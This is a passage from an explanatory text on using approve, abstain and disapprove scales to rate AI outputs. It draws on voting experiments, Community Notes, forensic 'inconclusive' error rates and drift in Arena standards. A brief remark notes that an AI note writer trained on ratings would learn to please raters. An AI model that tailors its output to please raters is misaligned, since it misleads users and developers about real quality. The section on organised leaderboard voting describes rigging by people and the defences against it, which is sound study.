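A second part of the experiment, in Strasbourg, compared the scales 0, 1, 2 and −1, 0, +1. A blank counted as the lowest grade on both scales, and the ballot instructions said so. This removes a doubt about the 2012 experiment described earlier, in which blanks counted differently on the two scales. On the 0, 1, 2 scale, Le Pen averaged 0.15 points above the lowest grade and the little-known Jacques Cheminade averaged 0.14. On the −1, 0, +1 scale, she averaged 0.18 points above the lowest grade and he averaged 0.37. Many voters deliberately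 avoided giving an unfamiliar candidate a −1, which a purely strategic voter would have no reason to do.

These results should be reassuring for a project whose raters have little at stake, but they are weak evidence about how raters would behave on a contested leaderboard. The experimental ballots did not decide an election, and Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted such a rule, because parties and the media would explain how to use it. Only a little over half of the voters at these polling stations took part, and people who volunteer to test a voting method may be unusually interested in expressing themselves.

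A mixture of sincere and strategic raters can produce worse results than a group in which everyone exaggerates. Suppose 100 people rate an answer and 12 of them are fans of the model that wrote it. Of the other 88, 20 approve, 30 disapprove and 38 abstain because they are unsure. The fans all approve, so the answer passes by 32 to 30, even though the other raters who gave a verdict opposed it by three to two. The fans are 12% of the raters but cast 19% of the verdicts. If a binary scale had forced the 38 to choose and they had split like the other 50, the answer would have failed by about 53 to 47. This favors the binary scale for contested items, if unsure raters tend to lean toward the correct verdict.

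### When abstaining is the strategic choice

In 1994, almost a million people in Illinois voted for governor but not on a constitutional amendment, although the amendment came first on the same ballot. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) describes this as a puzzle for theories of voting. These people were already in the booth, so another vote would have taken almost no effort.

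Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, explain such abstentions as a way of leaving the decision to people who know more. They show that a poorly informed voter who is indifferent between the options can strictly prefer to abstain, even when voting takes no time or effort. The argument applies to people who share a goal, such as raters who all want the project to release good answers and reject bad ones.

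Suppose a pharmacist and two lay raters judge a drug answer by majority, with a coin flip for ties. The pharmacist knows whether the answer is safe, and the lay raters have no idea. If both lay raters abstain, the verdict is always right. If one guesses and the other abstains, the guesser agrees with the pharmacist half the time and changes nothing. The other half of the time she creates a tie, and the coin flip gives the wrong verdict in half of those cases, so the group is right only 75% of the time. Her guess can affect the result only when it is wrong, which is the "curse".

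The endpoint argument fails here because the rater doesn't know which result she wants. Her stake is positive if the answer is safe and negative if it isn't. Before she thinks about the other raters, the two possibilities balance, so she is indifferent. Once she realizes that her vote matters only when it contradicts someone better informed, abstaining looks better than either verdict.

This advice changes when a rater is biased. Suppose a fan who approves every answer joins the group, and one of the two lay raters abstains. If the answer is unsafe, the pharmacist's and the fan's votes cancel out, and the result depends on the other lay rater. If she always disapproves, she cancels the fan's vote and lets the pharmacist decide, so the group is right every time even though she knows nothing about the drug.

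Battaglini and colleagues tested both predictions with 56 Princeton students. In each round, the software put students into groups of seven, and each group had to identify which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Every student privately drew one of eight balls. Two of the balls showed which jar it was, and the other six were white and revealed nothing. The students could then vote for jar 1, vote for jar 2 or abstain. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. In some rounds, the computer added two or four votes for jar 1, whichever jar was correct, and the students knew how many.

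Students who had seen a coloured ball voted for the correct jar every time. The table shows what the others did when the two jars were equally likely.

| Computer votes for jar 1 | Abstained | Predicted | Voted for jar 2 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 64% | 43% | 36% |
| 4 | 19% | 24% | 77% | 76% |

In other sessions, jar 1 was the right answer five times out of nine. Yet 58% of the uninformed students voted for jar 2, the less likely answer, when the computer cast four votes for jar 1, compared with 7% when it cast none. The theory was less accurate in the sessions with uneven odds and no computer votes. It predicted that all uninformed students would abstain, but about 20% voted for jar 1.

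The students knew exactly how many biased votes there were, and those who drew a white ball knew they had no information. Most raters have neither advantage. A lay rater who reads a fluent but false answer about a drug may wrongly think she knows enough to judge it. Deferring to experts also works only if experts rate the same item, so it can't work when each item has only one rater. A project that wants lay raters to defer should tell them that a pharmacist will see the answer too.

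The students' votes for jar 2 helped their groups, but similar votes would be harmful as training data. If a rater disapproves of an answer only to cancel out another rater's favoritism, the rating doesn't reflect the answer's quality, but a reward model would still learn to score the answer lower. Developers who suspect that some raters are biased should remove or correct the biased ratings and ask the other raters to keep judging the output in front of them.

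### Blocking an output by abstaining

A quorum can let raters block an output by abstaining when disapproving would not. Suppose 100 people rate an output, which passes if it has more approvals than disapprovals and at least 50 verdicts in total, not counting abstentions. Thirty approve, 25 are opposed and 45 honestly abstain. The output passes if the 25 opponents disapprove, because there are then 55 verdicts, but it fails if they abstain, because there are only 30.

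| What the opponents do | Approvals | Disapprovals | Verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 disapprove | 30 | 25 | 55 | Passes |
| Six abstain, 19 disapprove | 30 | 19 | 49 | Fails |
| All 25 abstain | 30 | 0 | 30 | Fails |

If the opponents disapprove, they give the output the number of verdicts it needs to pass. They can block it if just six of them abstain. If they all abstain, the record shows 30 approvals and no disapprovals, so an analyst may conclude that the output was merely hard to judge and send it to an expert, when a quarter of the raters wanted to reject it.

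Counting abstentions towards the quorum would stop this tactic, but opponents could then leave the item blank, which is easy on a public website and harder in a paid project that requires an answer. A project could instead require a minimum number of approvals, say 25, as well as more approvals than disapprovals. The output in the example would then pass whatever the opponents did, and abstaining would never help them more than disapproving. However, an output on an obscure subject with 20 approvals and no disapprovals would fail.

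A project could also drop the quorum and let a single approval pass an output. This may be acceptable for a joke or a choice of layout. For medical advice, it would be safer to keep asking qualified raters until a fixed number have given a verdict. That takes longer, but if an opponent abstains to block the output, the project asks someone else.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, shows how a large rating system can work when many raters have a stake in the result. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Many raters would like notes to appear on their opponents' posts but not on their allies'. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can study how the system handles raters who want a particular result.

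The middle level, "somewhat helpful", counts as half of a "helpful" rating, so it is neutral. A user who can't judge a note doesn't rate it. If X added up these ratings, a partisan would have no reason to choose the middle level.

X instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. The core of the method is a statistical model that explains each rating as the sum of four parts:

- a baseline for all ratings
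- the rater's general leniency
- the note's general helpfulness
- the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's slant

The software infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings rather than asking about their politics. It fits the model so that slant explains as much of a note's support as possible. X displays the note only if the remaining support, the note's general helpfulness, is high enough.

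In a simplified example, 80 raters are on the left and 20 are on the right. Among them, 90% of the left and 10% of the right approve of note P, while 65% of each group approve of note Q. On a simple average, P wins by 74% to 65%. If the two groups count equally, P gets 50% and Q still gets 65%, so Q wins. Recruiting 80 more left-wing raters with the same opinions would raise P's simple average to 81%, but its balanced score would stay at 50%. Exaggeration still has some effect, since P's balanced score would rise to 55% if the remaining tenth of the left also approved of it.

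This makes it harder for one side to win by outnumbering the other, but it has drawbacks. Each side can withhold support from accurate notes that embarrass it, so those notes may never appear. Most proposed notes are not displayed, although many of them are poor or have too few ratings. Agreement between opposing groups also doesn't prove that a note is true, since both may believe the same error. And a patient manipulator could build a misleading record by rating unimportant notes as the other side would, then take advantage of that record when rating a note they care about.

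Since 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, which people rate in the same way as human-written notes. AI writers can respond to far more posts, but the number of careful raters may not grow to match. Suppose a note usually gets 16 honest ratings and four from an organised group, so the group supplies 20% of the ratings. If the number of notes doubles and each gets only eight honest ratings, the group can supply a third of the ratings on a note by concentrating on it. An AI writer trained on these ratings would also learn to please the raters, with the risks described earlier for reward models.

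### Organised voting on AI leaderboards

Public AI leaderboards also attract voters with a stake in the result. A high rank brings a developer publicity and customers, and people have bet money on which company's model will rank first. Arena hides the models' names, but a determined voter can often guess them. Some models reveal their maker when asked, and others have recognisable habits of phrasing or formatting. Researchers have shown that software can identify many models from their replies with high accuracy. In their simulations, hundreds or a few thousand targeted votes were then enough to move a model up the rankings.

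A modest number of votes can change the rankings because leading models often have similar scores. Suppose a model has won half of its 5,000 matches against equally strong opponents. If supporters add 200 wins, its win rate rises to about 52% and its Elo rating rises by roughly 13 points, which could move it past several rivals.

If each match pairs two of 100 models at random, the supporters' model appears in one match out of 50, so they would have to go through about 10,000 matches to cast those 200 votes. They can also help their model in matches where it doesn't appear by voting against a close rival, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates all the strengths together. A tie or skip option lets them get through the matches that don't interest them without casting random votes, which might reveal what they are doing.

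The simulations show that such attacks are feasible, but they don't measure how often people carry them out. Leaderboard operators can limit how many votes an account may cast, require a login, look for accounts with unusual patterns, and discard suspicious votes. These measures also inconvenience honest users, and a filter for unusual voters may remove a specialist with genuinely unusual preferences.

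### What the remedies cost

Taking the median instead of the sum removes the benefit of exaggerating for raters who want the score to match their own opinion, but not for those who want a particular answer to win. Suppose five people rate an answer at 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90 out of 100. The mean is 68 and the median is 70. If the person who gave 60 tries to pull the score down by changing her rating to 0, the mean falls to 56 but the median stays at 70. No other rating she could give would bring the median closer to 60. If she wants the answer to win, however, she can raise the median to 80 by changing her rating to 100.

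The median is also very coarse on a three-way scale. In the earlier section on counting, replies A and C had 60 and 66 approvals out of 100, so both have a median of "approve" and tie. Reply B, with 35 approvals and 60 abstentions, has a median of "abstain". A project ranking many outputs would lose most of its information, so median scoring makes more sense on a scale with more points.

Random assignment prevents a model's fans from choosing to rate the same item. Suppose 50 of a project's 10,000 raters are fans of a particular model. If raters can choose their items, all 50 can rate the same answer. If the software picks five raters at random for each answer, the chance that fans form a majority is about 1 in 800,000. The protection is much weaker in a small pool. With three fans among ten cardiologists, the chance that all three end up on a panel of five is 1 in 12. Random assignment also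 sends tax questions to pharmacists, who should then abstain, so the project needs to draw raters at random from those who know the subject. A public website can't easily assign items at random because its users decide what to rate.

Hiding which system wrote an output helps when raters have a stake in a particular model or company. It doesn't stop a campaigner who wants chatbots to take her side on abortion, because she can see the position in the answer. To hide a model's identity completely, the project might also have to remove its distinctive formatting, and raters would then no longer judge what users see. Hiding the running totals has fewer drawbacks and makes it harder to abuse a quorum, since raters who oppose a result can't tell whether the item is short of verdicts.

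Abstention can also be a remedy if it lets honest raters declare an interest. If the list of reasons for abstaining included "I have a stake in the result", an employee who recognises her own company's model could withdraw without pretending that she couldn't judge the answer. Raters who intend to manipulate the result won't choose that reason, but a paid project can make failing to declare an interest a breach of contract. A public leaderboard with anonymous voters can't enforce such a rule.

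## Checking that the scale works in use

Raters may misuse the middle option because they have a stake in the result. They may also abstain because they are tired, or approve outputs they can't judge. A project should therefore test the scale before adopting it and keep checking it afterwards. A sensible order is to run a trial, look at who abstains and when, measure accuracy on gold questions, and finally ask some abstainers for a verdict anyway.

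### A trial against the binary scale

The project should randomly assign raters to the binary or the three-way scale and give both groups outputs from the same pool. If raters chose for themselves, the more careful ones might prefer the three-way scale, which would make it look better than it is. Pay should be the same in both groups, unlike in Shah and Zhou's experiments, so that any difference comes from the scale.

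The two scales should be compared on the accuracy of the final decisions. Accuracy among verdicts is a poor substitute because it usually rises when raters can skip hard items. Suppose raters on the binary scale get 75 of 100 replies right. Raters on the three-way scale get 65 right and 15 wrong, and abstain on 20, which go to a pharmacist who is always right. The three-way group ends with 85 correct decisions, an apparent gain of ten.

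But the pharmacist could have helped the binary group too. If she checked 20 of its replies at random, she would correct about five mistakes, and the group would end with 80 correct. The abstain button therefore adds five correct replies per hundred, and it would add none if raters abstained at random.

A trial also needs many raters. If their true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and each group has 20 raters, the standard error of the difference between the groups is at least 2.5 points, however many replies each rater judges. A five-point gain would then be barely distinguishable from chance.

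### Who abstains, on what and when

The overall abstention rate shows little about why raters abstain. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, address the same problem in forensic examination. Examiners decide whether two fingerprints came from the same finger or two bullets came from the same gun, and they can abstain by answering "inconclusive".

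Luby and Kadane imagine eight examiners who each judge four items, where a quarter of all their judgments are inconclusive. In one version, two examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do. In the other, all eight answer "inconclusive" only on the same item. To tell such cases apart, Luby and Kadane calculate the variance in abstention rates between examiners and between items, then divide the variance between examiners by the sum of the two. The result is 100% when only the examiners differ and 0% when only the items do.

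In a fingerprint study with 169 examiners, this figure was 6.5% for matching prints and 15.5% for nonmatching ones, so abstentions depended mostly on the prints. In a bullet study, it was 53% for matching pairs. For nonmatching pairs, it was 74% among examiners willing to rule out a gun based on fine marks. Abstentions in that study therefore depended heavily on the examiner.

The calculation can mislead if some raters receive harder items. Luby and Kadane also fit a model that accounts for this, in which the probability of a verdict is σ(θ + ζ), where θ is the examiner's tendency to give verdicts, ζ is the item's tendency to receive them, and σ is the logistic function. Under this model, the examiners' share for nonmatching bullets was 87% instead of 74%. A rating project can fit the same model if several raters judge each item and the software stores every answer.

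Raters can abstain at very different rates even if none of them is lazy. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports that 7% of the examiners in the bullet study worked under laboratory policies against ruling out a gun on fine marks alone. These examiners had to abstain on comparisons that others could decide. Raters from different vendors may likewise have different instructions. Similar abstention rates don't prove that raters are diligent either, because boredom could make them all abstain equally often.

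Small samples also produce misleading differences. A rater who abstains on 30% of items in the long run has about a 1 in 13 chance of abstaining on either none or at least six of the next ten.

Comparing early and late abstentions can reveal fatigue, but only if the project shuffles the items. Comparing all morning ratings with all night ratings is less reliable, because different people may work at night. The time before each abstention is also useful. Someone who abstains on a two-page reply after four seconds hasn't read it, although she may have seen at once that it was about a subject outside her expertise, such as cardiology.

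### Accuracy on gold questions

The project should next check whether raters who abstain more are right more often when they do give a verdict. It should calculate both coverage and accuracy on the gold questions for each rater, because a wider abstention band normally lowers coverage and raises accuracy.

Suppose two people each judge 50 gold replies. Dana abstains on 5 and gets 36 of the other 45 right (80%). Emil abstains on 25 and gets 24 of the other 25 right (96%). If the penalty is 1 point for a wrong verdict and 0.3 for an abstention, Dana's total is 10.5 and Emil's is 8.5. If the penalty for an abstention is 0.4, both totals are 11, and above that Dana is the better rater. Ranking by accuracy alone would put Emil first whatever the penalty for abstaining.

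Averages can also hide a few very poor raters. Monson and colleagues found that 139 of the 173 examiners made no errors on bullets, while one examiner declared four of 18 nonmatching pairs to be matches.

Gold questions should look like ordinary work. Luby and Kadane point out that examiners in the fingerprint and bullet studies knew they were taking part in research, and probably understood that a low rate of false matches would help their profession. This may have made them more cautious than they are in real cases, though the lower stakes could have had the opposite effect. According to the magazine Undark (2026), a 2025 analysis led by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich also focused on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of details that could bias them. A rating project can check whether raters recognise its gold questions by comparing their abstention rates on those questions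 and on similar ordinary items.

Experts should establish the gold answers, because agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that a verdict is right. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a fast classifier called Jev alongside three language models. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have.

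The experts should also include some hard items. If they keep only replies they agreed on immediately, raters will abstain less on gold questions than on real work, and the project will overestimate its coverage.

### Asking abstainers for an answer

Gold questions show how good the verdicts are, but not what raters would have said about the items they abstained on. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, objects to the "inconclusive" option for this reason: the option removes the hardest comparisons from the test, so nobody learns how well examiners perform on them, and performance on the rest looks better.

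A project can keep the abstain option and still check whether raters use it too readily. The software saves each abstention and, for a small random sample, shows the rater a follow-up question, "If you had to choose, would you approve or disapprove?" If the question appeared every time, some raters would guess from the start to avoid the extra step. The forced answer shouldn't affect the rater's pay or replace the abstention in the results. Experts then judge the same outputs, and if the forced answers match their judgments well above chance, raters are abstaining too readily.

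The abstention band determines how far above chance the accuracy of forced answers can be before it indicates a problem. With the earlier band of 0.3 to 0.7, well-calibrated raters would get about 60% of forced answers right, so a result near 60% means the scale is working as intended. But if 75% of 200 forced answers are right, which is more than four standard errors above 60%, the raters knew more than the instructions require for a verdict.

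Raters who guess can be right more than half the time. Suppose 80% of the sampled outputs are acceptable, and raters who can't tell good from bad approve 80% of them at random. They will be right 68% of the time. The project should therefore calculate accuracy separately for acceptable and unacceptable outputs and average the two figures. In this example they are 80% and 20%, so the average is 50%. An average well below 50% suggests that the outputs are misleading raters, in which case more lay votes would do harm.

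The bullet study came close to using a forced follow-up. Examiners who answered "inconclusive" could specify that the marks showed some agreement, some disagreement or neither. Monson and colleagues classified 2,149 inconclusive bullet answers this way. Of these, 1,176 leaned towards a verdict, and 74% of those leaned the right way, with similar figures for matching and nonmatching pairs. Some of the leaning answers came from examiners whose laboratories didn't let them go further, and examiners didn't have to pick a side in the other 973. Still, many examiners had evidently seen something in the marks that a plain "inconclusive" would have hidden. They may still have been right to withhold a verdict, since a false match can help to convict an innocent person.

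### Telling the causes apart

The checks are most useful in combination, because the usual causes of excessive abstention leave different patterns.

| | Shirking | Lack of expertise | Unclear criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who abstains | A few raters, much more than others with similar items | Most raters without training in the subject | Experts and lay raters alike |
| On which outputs | All subjects, especially long replies | Particular subjects | Outputs that raise the same question of interpretation |
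| When | Often within seconds, and more towards the end of a session | Throughout the session | Throughout, until the instructions change |
| Forced answers | Well above chance once the rater has read the output | Close to chance | Experts disagree with one another |

These patterns are only a reason to investigate. A pharmacist who abstains on long replies late in the day may be shirking, or may be tired and just need a shorter shift. Before penalising anyone, the project should read the reasons raters gave and have someone else judge a sample of the same outputs. *Blind testing in firearms* describes a similar procedure at a laboratory, where an examiner who reaches an inconclusive result must record the reason, and a second examiner then agrees or disagrees with it.

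### How an error rate can flatter

A project may get very different error rates from the same answers. Suppose raters give 60 correct verdicts and 2 wrong ones, and abstain on 38 outputs.

| How abstentions count | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not as errors | 2 of 100 | 2% |
| Left out | 2 of 62 | 3.2% |
| As half an error each | 21 of 100 | 21% |
| As errors | 40 of 100 | 40% |

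The 2% figure is the most favorable, because extra abstentions can only lower it. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with two imaginary methods, one that always answers "inconclusive" and one that is always right. Both have an error rate of 0%, though the first is useless.

Swofford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology conclude that two error rates are not enough when there are three possible answers, and recommend publishing the share of each answer for each true state. The following table does this with counts for the 100 outputs above.

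| Expert verdict | Raters approve | Raters abstain | Raters disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (70) | 55 | 14 | 1 |
| Unacceptable (30) | 1 | 24 | 5 |

The raters still gave only two wrong verdicts, but they rejected just five of the 30 unacceptable outputs. A developer who hired them to find faults would learn almost nothing useful from the 2% error rate.

Readers also need to know how sure raters had to be before giving a verdict. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that forensic examiners who lower their threshold when the other evidence against a suspect looks strong should at least disclose that they did so. A rater who has heard that a model is nearly always right may also lower her threshold.

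### The dispute over "inconclusive" findings

Firearms examiners have argued over these calculations for years, because courts consider error rates when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. Published error rates from recent studies are typically below 1%, according to Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*. The bullet study by Monson and colleagues, all from the laboratory of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), shows why critics object. It produced these results for bullets:

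| True source | Identification (same gun) | Inconclusive | Elimination (different gun) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 |

When the bullets came from different guns, examiners wrongly declared a match in 20 of 2,842 comparisons, or 0.7%. The error rate rises to 2.0% if inconclusive answers are left out, and to 66% if they are counted as errors.

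Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an examiner who calls a comparison inconclusive is wrong if the marks are clear enough for a verdict. They propose letting a panel of experts, or the majority of the participants, decide which comparisons really are inconclusive. Faigman (2022), in *The Field of Firearms Forensics is Flawed*, compares firearms studies to a true-or-false exam on which "I don't know" earns full marks.

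*Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2021) re-examined several studies. The AFTE range is the answer scale of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners. Inconclusive rates differed sharply between regions with different training and reporting norms. In some regions, examiners also answered "inconclusive" notably more often when the items came from different sources. In the FBI study, too, examiners were inconclusive on 65% of nonmatching bullets and 20% of matching ones. An inconclusive answer was therefore mild evidence that the guns were different. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency and urged prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

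Hofmann and colleagues consider, among other treatments, counting an inconclusive answer as an elimination. In the FBI study, this leaves the false-match rate at 0.7% but raises the rate of missed matches from 2.9% to 23%. This treatment would suit an AI project that withholds every output that lacks an approval.

Monson and colleagues reply that a fired bullet may not carry enough information, because it can deform on impact, corrode or pick up dirt, and the gun may have left only faint marks. Their study deliberately made comparisons difficult by using steel-jacketed bullets and consecutively manufactured guns. They argue that an examiner who can't tell should say so instead of guessing, and they regard inconclusive answers as a safeguard against false matches. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* supports this position with decision theory,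 much as Chow's rule supports abstaining when an error would be serious.

They also doubt that a consensus can settle which answers were right. In a study of palm prints, examiners declared a match in 45 cases where the consensus was that the prints came from different people, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them. Biedermann and Kotsoglou likewise object to calling an inconclusive decision an error, because two bullets either came from the same gun or didn't, and an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which.

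The examiners have a good case that an honest "inconclusive" isn't a false statement, but this doesn't justify using 0.7% as the main measure of their skill, because that figure would fall if they became more reluctant to declare a match without becoming more skilled. Across bullets and cartridge cases, they were inconclusive on about 45% of comparisons. *A call for open science in forensics* objects that each examiner's sense of when to abstain therefore affects the measured accuracy.

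Luby and Kadane suggest a compromise in which only the share of inconclusive answers that their model attributes to examiners counts as failures. This raises the failure rate for nonmatching fingerprints from 0.1% to 4.2%. For nonmatching bullets, among examiners willing to rule out a gun on fine marks, the rate rises from 0.8% to 50.7%. These adjusted rates can't establish how many individual answers were mistakes, because variation between examiners shows that they apply different standards but not which standard is right.

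A related exchange about handwriting shows that the treatment of inconclusive decisions sometimes matters little. Examiners wrongly attributed two samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, excluded the inconclusive decisions and got 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted these decisions as neither errors nor correct, and had published several versions of the rate, including his. An AI project can avoid this kind of argument by publishing the full table from the start.

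Even with the full table, readers should be careful about how far they trust an individual verdict. In the FBI study, a third of the pairs were true matches, and 98% of the declared bullet matches were right. If only 5% of the pairs had been true matches, the same examiners would have been right about 85% of the time when they declared a match. Likewise, approvals may be less reliable in real work than on gold questions if real outputs are more often bad.

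### Rising standards on Arena

A scale that passes every check in January may produce different results in June because raters have changed how good an output must be for them to accept it. This change is called drift of standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, by Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu, examines it in 1,260,967 blind votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. In every vote, raters compared models that weren't supposed to change, because the developer had either published the model's weights or offered a dated version as fixed.

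In their model of a vote, the voter perceives the two answers as having qualities *a* and *b*, and she accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold *r*. If neither does, she votes "both are bad". Suppose she perceives qualities of 6 and 5. With a threshold of 5.5, she picks the first answer. With a threshold of 6.5, she rejects both, although she still thinks the first is better.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers, while the share of ties stayed about the same.

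The ranking of the models was much more stable. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of the time, with no clear trend. A change of up to 1.9 points in either direction would be within the margin of error, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points over the same period. The stronger model's share fell at first in 2023, but the data for those months cover few votes and a small set of early models.

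Chen, Zheng and Zhu then tested other explanations. People might have asked harder questions, developers might have changed how they ran the models, Arena might have changed its website, or different people might have started voting.

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty, and for the conversation | 1.57 |
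| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

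The rise remains in all these comparisons, though its size varies. Checking answer length can reveal changes such as a new system prompt or length limit, but not every change in how a company runs a model. The evidence on prompts is also indirect, because the data contain labels such as "code" or "requires domain knowledge" but not the text of the prompts. For prompts that recurred often, the estimate was similar, at 1.61 points, but too imprecise to rule out the possibility of no change.

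Both newcomers and returning voters became harsher, so a change in who votes can't easily explain the whole trend. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make people harsher in the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu think that people gradually come to expect more as AI improves. They can't confirm this, because the average quality of the models on Arena rose almost linearly with time, and other influences may have risen the same way. Also, a voter who had learned to notice more flaws would vote the same way as one with a higher threshold.

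The "same voter" results are weaker evidence than they sound, because Arena's data identify voters by a code derived from their IP address. Many people at an office or university may share one address, and one person may vote from several. If sceptics gradually replaced enthusiasts on a shared network, the data would show a single voter becoming harsher. The comparison also covers only the 6% of identifiers that Arena recorded over at least a month. A paid project whose raters log in to personal accounts could test much better whether individual raters become harsher.

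The data end in August 2024, so they don't cover the much stronger models released since. If the share for an unchanged pair had kept rising at the same pace, it would have gained another 44 points by October 2026, but the data can't show whether the rise continued, slowed or stopped. Arena's voters also choose to take part, and because they have no abstain button, the study can't show whether abstention drifts too.

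### Dates and fixed reference items

Drift can hide real improvement. A typical model from Arena's comparisons in August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all comparisons was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu corrected for such a shift in 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they measured the monthly change in "both are bad" votes on pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that from the change in the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to get significantly worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average was 0.19, and only three models still had a significant rise. Most of the drift was therefore common to all the models, so a reference group can remove it.

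A rating project can use a fixed set of saved replies as its reference group. This is a stricter control than using unchanged models, which still receive new questions. Suppose raters approve 73% of the reference replies in January and 62% in June, while approval of the project's chatbot falls from 75% to 71%. The reference replies are the same in both months, so their 11-point drop reflects a tougher standard. Adding those 11 points to the chatbot's June figure gives about 82% by January's standard, so the chatbot has probably improved.

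Adding percentage points works badly near 0% or 100%, since a chatbot with 95% approval would end up at 106%. The project can correct the log-odds instead. The fall from 73% to 62% lowers the log-odds of approval by about 0.5, and adding 0.5 to the chatbot's log-odds in June gives about 80%. On a three-way scale, the project should also track abstentions on the reference replies. Approval could fall because raters have become harsher or because they abstain more, and the two problems have different remedies.

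Raters who see the same reply every month may remember their earlier verdict, so the reference set should be large enough for each person to see a given reply only once. A single bad week can also mislead. In the Arena data, allowing for events that affected all votes in the same week more than doubled the margin of error. As AI improves, raters may eventually reject nearly all the old replies, which would make further drift hard to detect. The project can replace a few replies at a time and have raters judge old and new ones together for a while to link the two sets.

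Changes in raters' standards also affect training data, whichever scale raters use. If raters judged one chatbot's replies in January and its successor's in June, a reward model trained on both sets may learn that the successor's style is worse, when only the raters' standard has changed. The developer should therefore record the date of every approval, disapproval and abstention. It can then let the threshold for approval vary by month during training and use the reference replies to estimate it.

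Some drift reflects a real change in what people need, so a company that removed all of it could train its chatbot to meet the needs users had two years ago. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend publishing both the current approval rate and the rate measured against a fixed standard.
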